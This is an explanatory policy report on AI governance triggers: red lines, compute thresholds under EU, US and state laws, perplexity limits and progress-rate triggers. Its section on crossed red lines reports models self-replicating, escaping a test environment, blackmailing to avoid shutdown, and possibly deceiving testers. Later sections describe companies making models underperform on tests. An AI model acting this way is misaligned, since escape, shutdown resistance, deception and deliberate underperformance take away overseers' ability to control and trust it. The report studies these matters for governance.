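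### The case for limits without exceptions

A red line leaves less to dispute than a capability threshold because it is unconditional. Under a capability threshold, a company and its regulator must settle both whether the model has reached the specified level and whether its safeguards are adequate. A red line removes the second question, so a company can't exempt a dangerous model by being optimistic about its safeguards.

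This advantage disappears if the level is vague. A company can dispute what "substantially" means in "No AI system may substantially help people design weapons" just as easily as it can dispute whether its filters work, even though the rule sounds absolute. A red line is clear in practice only if it has an agreed test and a passing score.

Red lines are also harder to weaken under pressure. Anthropic first loosened its promise to pause and then withdrew it, giving a reason each time. Pressure to make an exception is strongest when a company has a finished model that could earn billions and a rival is about to release a similar one. If a limit applies regardless of what rivals do, the company cannot justify an exception by arguing that its own model adds little risk. But a company can revise its own red line as easily as any other promise, so this argument mostly supports limits that someone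 else enforces.

The campaigners' main argument, made in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, is that red lines are the minimum on which states can agree, because even rivals want to avoid a disaster that crosses borders. The call cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

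These treaties show that hostile governments can agree to restrain themselves, but the treaties are weaker precedents for unconditional limits on capability. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, because industry needs them, so its limits depend heavily on purpose and quantity. The Biological Weapons Convention has a broad ban but no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Judging by this record, a treaty on AI would probably allow some exceptions, and would need inspectors to be effective.

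### Three objections

The most practical objection to banning a dangerous ability is that such abilities are usually useful too. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help criminals break in or help the manufacturer fix the flaws first. A ban would prohibit both uses, and defenders in countries that obeyed it would face attackers in countries that didn't.

Supporters can reply that some abilities, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving regulators, have almost no good use. For abilities with many good uses, a red line could cover only the dangerous circumstances. The Global Call's cyber example would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure, but would still allow controlled release to defenders. This is sensible, but it makes the limit depend on mitigations again. Strict red lines therefore suit resistance to shutdown much better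 than hacking.

Another objection is that developers may discover that a model has crossed a red line only after training it, or after it has done harm. Abilities can appear unexpectedly, and a thief may have copied the weights by the time developers notice. The Shanghai framework addresses this with yellow lines, which call for stronger controls before a model reaches the red line. IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers to show that a model is below the line, so developers who don't know whether it is have not met that burden.

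Showing that a model is below a red line is difficult. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 trials without a single success. For a limit of 0.1%, they need about 3,000. The result also holds only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. A regulator who demanded strong proof would therefore stop many models that are below the line. That may be justified for the worst dangers, but it effectively moves the line to a lower level of ability.

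The remaining objection is that a ban doesn't account for benefits or better safeguards. Suppose a model could help design both vaccines and biological weapons. Banning it might be right if safeguards stopped half of the attempts at misuse. But if later safeguards stopped 99.9% of attempts, the same ban might lead to more deaths than it prevented.

Governments can redraw a red line. It is unconditional in the sense that a developer cannot earn an exception for its own model, but the rule itself can change. An international body could review the evidence every year and move the line for everyone. This would keep the decision away from the company that wants to release the model, which is a large part of a red line's purpose. Regular reviews would bring back some of the bargaining that red lines are supposed to prevent, although governments would do the bargaining in advance and, hopefully,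 in public. However, treaties can take years to amend, so a red line could lag behind AI safeguards, which can change in months.

### Which lines models may already have crossed

No government or international body has the job of declaring that a model has crossed one of the Beijing lines. Researchers, companies and politicians make such claims, and they measure different things.

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai made the earliest prominent claim that AI had passed a red line, in this case self-replication. Two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. But the researchers had told the models to do it and given them software for operating the computer, so the copying had human approval and a good deal of assistance. The models also did not have to steal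 their weights from a guarded server, which would probably be the hardest step for a leading company's model.

Shanghai AI Laboratory reached a milder conclusion in July 2025, finding that none of the models it tested had crossed a red line. Some reasoning models had crossed the yellow line for self-replication, and most models had crossed the one for persuasion. Those results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

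AI is now closer to crossing the Beijing line by improving itself than by copying itself. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. People still approve and assist the work, so on a literal reading the company has not crossed the line. That is less reassuring as AI does more of the research and the people approving it understand less of it.

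The evidence of a crossing is stronger for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview completed a full attack on a simulated company network, and OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. Stanciuc reports that in July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fifteen state attorneys general responded by demanding that evidence be preserved. The leaders' September statement also said that AI systems had recently gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems".

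This evidence does not prove that a model can cause "serious financial losses" by itself, partly because nobody has defined "serious". But the Beijing line concerns what a system is able to do, and a model that can take over a company's network could very likely cost that company a great deal of money. On that reading, at least one model has probably crossed the line, and its developer did not abandon the model.

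Whether a model crosses a red line on weapons depends on whether the line applies to the model alone or to the whole system, including its safeguards. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Without safeguards, a model at that threshold would give users roughly the kind of help that the Beijing scientists wanted to rule out, but working filters would block most of it.

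Power seeking is harder to judge, because whether conduct "unduly" increases a model's power depends partly on the model's aims, which testers can only infer. Stanciuc notes that blackmail-like behaviour has appeared in published evaluations from more than one company. Blackmail to avoid shutdown and escape from a test environment both look like improper attempts to gain influence, but researchers often design scenarios to elicit blackmail, and a model may break out of a test environment just to finish a task.

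A model crosses the deception red line if it consistently misleads its designers. No one has publicly shown that any model does this, but it cannot be ruled out, because a model that had crossed the line would pass tests of its behaviour.

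## What does a training-compute threshold measure, and what is it good for?

A training-compute threshold measures how much computation is used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how capable or dangerous the model will be. Regulators mainly use it to decide which models to examine first.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish it from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. One Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, can do up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

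For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers the model learns, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

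Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Training the same design on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let developers estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips, each running at half its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days.

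The short formula assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but a "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵, which is well over it. The lower figure is correct under the Commission's general method, which counts the operations the computer performs.

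### The figures in law

Governments have mostly set the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ floating-point operations. The EU uses 10²⁵ for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶.

| Rule | Training compute above | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | The Commission will usually treat it as a general-purpose model, whose provider has duties on documentation and copyright | In use |
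| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Act presumes systemic risk; the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to notify the government and report its security measures and red-teaming results | Rescinded in January 2025 |
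| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish information about its models; one with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, if the computing also cost more than $100 million | The developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan | Since amended to follow California's law more closely; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

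None of these laws bans models that exceed its compute threshold, but some proposed treaties would. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, lists four that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute: 10²⁴ FLOP in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. A compute threshold of this kind is a red line. The strictest limit is less than a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand, which suggests that they depend more on how cautious the proposers are than on measurements of where danger begins.

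### How the EU presumption works

Under the AI Act, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to meet this test. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding that threshold, or of learning that it will, so notice may be due before training begins.

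The provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue until the European Commission agrees. The Commission will not accept good safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class. For this purpose, at least, the EU has settled the dispute about whether a threshold should account for mitigations by considering them after a model is classified.

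The comparison with the most advanced models means that the standard rises over time. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have been among the leaders in 2023 but would probably be far behind them in late 2026, and its provider would then have a good case for removing it from the class. This partly answers the complaint that the EU's number is out of date. Oddly, though, a model can leave the class because someone else has built a better one, even if it is still just as able to help with a weapon.

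The Commission can also add a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission says that its AI Office has been receiving information from providers and talking with them since 2025, and that its enforcement powers over the most advanced models began on 2 August 2026.

### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and the margin of error

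In the EU, a model's training-compute total includes the main training run, fine-tuning (further training for particular skills or behaviour), and the compute used to produce any model weights that the developer starts from or merges in. California's law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

In the EU, developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training text that another AI model wrote), including samples they discard. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the compute for all 100. Compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data doesn't count, because it may be impossible to tell that data apart from other public text.

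In the example above, the model trained on 15 trillion tokens used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the developer selected part of that training text from two trillion tokens generated by a larger model with 400 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. If the developer publishes the generated text, the legal total falls back to 9 × 10²⁴, although the model is the same.

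As an indicative rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to teach that model new skills, almost enough to train a systemic-risk model from scratch, and usually not count as the modified model's provider. In 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications would reach the limit.

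Estimates of training compute may be off by 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. This error matters less than it seems because, as Heim and Koessler point out, the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. A 30% error therefore amounts to about ten weeks of growth.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute to choose which models to study more closely, then use the results to decide what protections those models need. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the size of online platforms in a similar way, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society. Having that many users is a reasonable sign that a platform should be checked, though it doesn't make the platform harmful.

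Their general principle is that a duty triggered by a crude measure should be light and easy to lift, and anything more burdensome needs a more accurate measure. Notifying a regulator takes little effort, so it does not matter much if a few harmless models cross the threshold. A developer may also have to take precautions, such as stronger protection against theft, provided it can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

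Compute suits this role because it is a single number that companies can calculate easily. They can also calculate it before training, whereas a capability test requires an existing model. Large training runs need so much money and hardware that developers plan them carefully, so a government can require good security before there is a model to steal.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A company could make its model do badly on a particular test while leaving its abilities largely intact. But if it cuts its training compute and keeps the same methods, it gets a weaker model. Research on "scaling laws" has found that models predict text more accurately, in a fairly regular way, as training compute rises, and models that predict text better tend to do better on useful tasks.

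Outsiders can, in principle, check how much compute a training run used. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without needing to see the customer's data or designs. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have so far all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

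Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at 10²⁶, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. A university laboratory or a new company could rarely have afforded to reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. This protection weakens every year because the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

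### The case against a fixed number

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that such thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. She found no explanation in any policy for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number.

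Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat larger ones. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

Falcon and Meta's small model differ less in compute than in parameters, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Meta's model was still better, largely because developers had learned to choose better data and train more efficiently in the months between the two.

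Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Scaling laws mainly forecast how well a model predicts text. Forecasts of particular skills, such as hacking, are much less reliable, and researchers often base them on fewer than 100 models. A government therefore has little scientific basis for saying that danger begins at 10²⁶ operations rather than 10²⁵.

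A single compute threshold also treats different kinds of model unevenly. A multilingual model needs more compute to reach the same standard in each language, so the threshold penalises developers for supporting more languages. Biological models need much less compute than chatbots, which is why the US order gave them a separate, lower threshold. At least one biological model had already used six times that much compute without clearly posing more danger than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

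Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. Their reply answers some of her objections. For instance, she points out that two models trained with the same compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. That would be a serious flaw if compute determined which safeguards a model needed, but when compute is used as a first filter, both models only get a closer look.

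The defense of compute thresholds as a first filter is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork, and tests can then clear the model, but a dangerous model below the threshold may not be tested. A first filter should therefore be judged mainly by how many dangerous models it misses, and Heim and Koessler accept that this number could grow as training becomes more efficient.

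### How many models are over each line

The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. The newest models on that list are from mid-2025, so the number is higher now. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, observers expected tens more models to pass this threshold within months.

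Far fewer models had crossed 10²⁶. The first in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶. The only other model with a numerical estimate above 10²⁶ was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10²⁶.

| Projection | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | Not given | About 30, with scenarios from 10 to 80 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
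| Epoch AI, start of 2030 | Not given | More than 200, with scenarios from 61 to 528 |

The figures come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They are middle estimates from spring 2025. Epoch AI counts only "notable" models with a new training run, so it excludes fine-tuned versions. In both studies, it expects the number of models above the thresholds to grow at an increasing rate. A regulator that can thoroughly examine ten models a year could not do the same for 80.

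These counts are rough because most leading companies no longer publish their training compute. When Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could easily be above or below the EU threshold.

The same estimates suggest that training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. GPT-5, which OpenAI released six months after Grok-3, was the stronger model. Yet *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, about a seventh of Grok-3's total. If that estimate is right, OpenAI's best model of summer 2025 was well above the EU threshold but below California's.

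### Reasoning, reinforcement learning and distillation

Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress with methods that add little or no compute to the main training run. One is to let a model reason while someone is using it, either by writing out a long chain of steps before it answers or by making many attempts and picking the best.

The computation used to run a trained model can vary widely. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and writes 100,000 tokens each time, it needs about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 100,000 times as much. Its training compute is the same in both cases. The model's capabilities therefore depend partly on how much its user will spend to run it, and a well-funded attacker may get more out of it than an ordinary customer can.

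Estimates of the effect on capability vary too. Hooker cites research suggesting that improvements after training, including reasoning, raise capability as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A model with these improvements, trained with 5 × 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could therefore match an unimproved model at the EU threshold. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that the gain could be a hundredfold for some capabilities, but gives this figure as an illustration rather than a measurement.

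The problem is serious in practice because some reasoning models perform well with relatively little training compute. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, although they beat much larger non-reasoning models at mathematics. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built by further training DeepSeek-V3. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests, while V3 had used only a third of the EU threshold.

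DeepSeek relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that teaching a model to reason can improve it a great deal with very little extra compute. A compute threshold can therefore miss a large gain in ability even if the regulator counts every operation, because the extra training adds so little to the total.

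Heim and Koessler recommended leaving out all training after the main run. In 2024 they found that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most 14% for large models, and that measuring it for every new version would be a burden. The scaling laws also applied only to the main run. Their advice is now outdated because developers can use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, and a rule that ignored it would encourage them to move compute there. The EU's wider count is better, although no established law relates the combined total to what a model can do.

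In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, which gives the small model much of the larger one's skill for a fraction of the compute. Under the EU's rules, the developer counts the compute used to generate private text with the large model, but not the compute used to train the large model. In the example above, if the 400-billion-parameter model had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, none of which would count toward the small model's total.

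Training compute is still related to capability, though less closely than before. The largest models can reason too, and developers usually distil from models that took a lot of compute to train. Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 exceeded the EU threshold. A compute threshold will probably still catch most of the leading models. It is worse at catching the models that follow a few months later and take less compute to train. Those models matter because their developers more often publish the weights for anyone to copy.

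### Would the proposed repairs work?

The simplest fix is to change the number. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany have pushed the EU to raise the threshold and ease the burden on local firms. France has a clear interest in a higher threshold, since Epoch AI estimates that two models from Mistral, a French company, are above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. In September, Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

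Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would reduce the workload but exempt models with greater capabilities, including GPT-5 by the estimates above. More efficient training is also a reason to lower the threshold. If efficiency triples every year, then after three years a developer can match an old 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. A regulator worried about that level of ability would have to lower the threshold and supervise far more companies. Heim and Koessler acknowledge both pressures, but no single threshold can resolve both.

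Exemptions help only with harmless models above the threshold. The EU already allows for these by letting a provider contest the presumption of systemic risk. For models below the threshold, the EU relies on the Commission's power to add them individually to the systemic-risk class. The Commission could have added a model like R1 this way, but only after someone had noticed what the model could do, so this approach loses the early warning that makes a compute threshold useful.

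Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically, so that regulators examine roughly the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on several measures including compute. A simpler version would set the threshold each year at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, about 11 notable models would exceed that threshold in 2030, a manageable number. Developers could still plan for the threshold if the regulator announced it in advance.

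A moving threshold is weak because it compares a model with other models. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, a run as large as today's largest will fall below a tenth of the maximum in about 20 months. By then, more developers will be able to afford a run of that size, and regulators will have stopped looking at the models it produces. That is acceptable only if today's leading models are harmless.

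Clearer counting rules have done more good. Hooker complained in 2024 that vague definitions made compute figures easy to manipulate, and she called for better definitions. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* repeated that call, and the Commission's guidelines have since supplied many of the definitions. Ansari lists four ways to avoid a compute threshold, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute at run time. On paper, the EU's rules now cover the first three in most cases, because a developer must count the compute used to produce any weights it starts from. The one-third rule leaves a gap when a different company fine-tunes the model.

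Lawmakers could close the distillation gap in a similar way. The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered any model distilled from one above its compute threshold, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. Such a rule would work for a company that distils its own models, but it would be hard to enforce against one that had quietly collected answers from a rival's model through ordinary accounts.

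Run-time compute is much harder to include. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests adding it to the measure, but the total depends mostly on how much people use the model. A chatbot that answers simple questions for a billion people uses far more compute than an agent that a few criminals run for a month. A limit on compute per task would track the danger more closely, but the user chooses how long a task runs, and the developer of a model with published weights can't see how long that is.

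Ansari would keep training compute as a first screen and add controls where people run the models, such as monitoring by cloud companies. Ansari reviews 20 controls, 15 of which already have a working commercial basis. But none is adequate against a powerful state that runs the model itself, and cloud companies cannot monitor a small model on somebody's own computer.

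## What other quantities have been proposed as triggers?

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 use quantities that fit none of the four kinds. One quantity is a score for how well a model predicts text. Others track how fast models are improving, how large a developer is, how many people use its models, or where they use them.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a huge amount of data. On this view, progress in prediction is the main thing to track.

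A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its perplexity on a text of n tokens is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. This means that its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

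Researchers often leave out the exponential and report the average, called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, which is about 1.39 in the example. OpenAI's published figures are log-perplexities, although Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, calls them perplexity scores. The published figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, or from about 2.7 to 2.2 in perplexity.

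The score depends on the test text. A standard contract is easier to predict than a conversation between friends, and any text is easier if the model saw it in training. Companies would therefore have to use the same text, which none of their models had seen before. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits it tested its models on only a small amount of such text.

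The score also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose a second model splits the example text into six tokens instead of three but gives the whole text the same probability, 1/64. Its perplexity is 2 instead of 4, although it predicts the text no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple per-token limit would restrict Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for. They were right, because scoring per character instead of per token gives both models in the example the same score.

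### What OpenAI wants at each limit

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define "well enough" as a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He does not propose a level for the limit, but in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he expects "further transformative capabilities" at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.7 and says he doesn't know what they will be.

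Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader proposal in the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. At each successive limit, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going further. The essay gives no number for any limit. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow.

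In a commentary on the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the rule a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since capability thresholds usually work by requiring safeguards at each step. But no company could break the rule as it stands, because it sets no levels and gives nobody the job of judging the safeguards. It also lacks a comparison with people, which perplexity would not supply because it measures a model against a text. Someone would still have to decide what score makes a model too capable for people to control.

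### What a perplexity limit would catch and miss

Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects gains from more efficient training. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who writes in a personal capacity as Tenobrus and considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

The main weakness of OpenAI's measure is that it covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and leaves out later work such as the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

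Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He fitted a line to data from 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The line predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best models with published weights improved by 13.3 points a year overall. A limit on perplexity might therefore cut the pace of progress by about half at most.

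That estimate is uncertain, and progress at a fixed perplexity could be anywhere from 35% to 75% of the overall pace. The result may also not apply to the leading companies' models. If those companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would probably spend more on the later stages, and progress would slow by less than half.

To check a company's score, an outsider would need a text the model had never seen and access to the model as it was before later training, including its token probabilities. Companies rarely give outsiders that access. A regulator could demand it, but a dishonest developer could still make its model look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite.

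A developer could also use a less obvious trick, adding a layer of software that moves 10% of the probability at every step to nonsense tokens. This would raise the log-perplexity by about 0.105, so a model with a true score of 0.69 would appear to score almost 0.8, much like OpenAI's newest published models. The developer could remove the layer after the test. An inspector who could examine the model would probably find the layer, but might not notice if the developer had instead trained the model less on the kind of text used in the test.

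Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, which seems plausible for a company that cooperates with inspectors. If each company calculates and publishes its own number, the number would mainly be useful for showing whether that company's models are improving faster. Mowshowitz also considers this use the most important at first.

### Progress faster than the trend

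Another kind of trigger is based on how quickly models are improving rather than how capable they are. Faster progress leaves less time to build defences against each new danger and may be a sign that AI is speeding up its own development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a trigger of this kind for automated AI research because nobody has enough experience of such research to model the harm it might cause.

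A model would cross the proposed threshold if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. The researchers derived this from company thresholds. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's is double the normal rate over a year. Three months at five times the normal rate produce 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double the rate produces 24 months' worth, so both add 12 months' worth to the usual amount. Google DeepMind's threshold mentions only progress "substantially accelerating", so it is compatible with either.

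The test has three steps. The evaluator chooses a measure of progress, for which the researchers recommend the ECI. The evaluator then fits a trend line to a company's scores over a fixed period in the past. Finally, the evaluator compares the company's newest leading model with one it released at least three months earlier:

rate of progress = (new score − old score) ÷ time between releases

If this rate is at least five times the slope of the trend line, the company has crossed the threshold.

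The baseline period for the trend has to stay fixed, because otherwise the trigger could miss a steady acceleration. If progress became 1.5 times faster every year and the evaluator always compared it with the previous year, the result would be 1.5 each time. After five years, progress would be more than seven times as fast as at the start, but a trigger set above 1.5 would never have gone off.

The researchers tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 when Anthropic published its system card in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 on the same scale 134 days earlier, so the rate of improvement was about 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's models had improved by 16.4 points a year between early 2024 and early 2025. Progress was therefore 2.66 times as fast as the earlier trend, well short of the threshold of five times. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175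 to cross it.

A factor of five is very permissive. A company that progressed at four times its normal rate for a year would gain 36 extra months' worth of progress, three times what the researchers' own threshold represents, without ever setting off the trigger. Counting the extra progress directly would avoid this problem. By that measure, Anthropic gained about seven extra months' worth of progress in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, more than half of the 12 months used in both companies' thresholds.

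The trigger also responds late. Only earlier models could have helped build Mythos Preview, so its score doesn't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up development of the next model. Anthropic avoided part of this delay by counting expected progress when it declared that its own acceleration threshold had been met.

Anyone can repeat the calculation with public scores and release dates, which is an advantage over most company thresholds. But companies can easily manipulate the release dates. Suppose a company finishes a model that scores 30 points more than one it released 120 days earlier. That is 5.6 times the normal rate on Anthropic's trend. If the company waits another 20 days to release it, the figure falls to 4.8 and the trigger does not go off. For this reason, the researchers suggest that outside auditors may need to look at unreleased models. A company could also lower a new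 model's score by giving it less time to reason during tests.

A fast rise in scores may come from a company buying many more chips, not from AI doing research. The researchers recommend checking for this, but also argue that very fast progress deserves extra precautions whatever its cause. This is sensible if the aim is to give society time to adapt, but fast progress alone would be a poor reason to restrict how a company uses AI in its research.

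### A wait before using a much stronger model

Anthropic's chief executive proposed that training a model with "significantly greater capabilities" should trigger a waiting period before the company can use it to improve future models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei includes the rule among five principles for legislation, as a way to prevent AI from building its own successors without human intervention or understanding.

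Amodei's proposal doesn't include a measure of "significantly greater". An agency could use a minimum gain on the ECI or a minimum fall in perplexity, or it could rely on expert judgement. Any minimum would encourage companies to improve their models in small steps. If the minimum were five ECI points, a company could train four models, each four points better than the last, and never have to wait. The total gain would be 16 points, the same as the gain from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. To prevent this, the agency could compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

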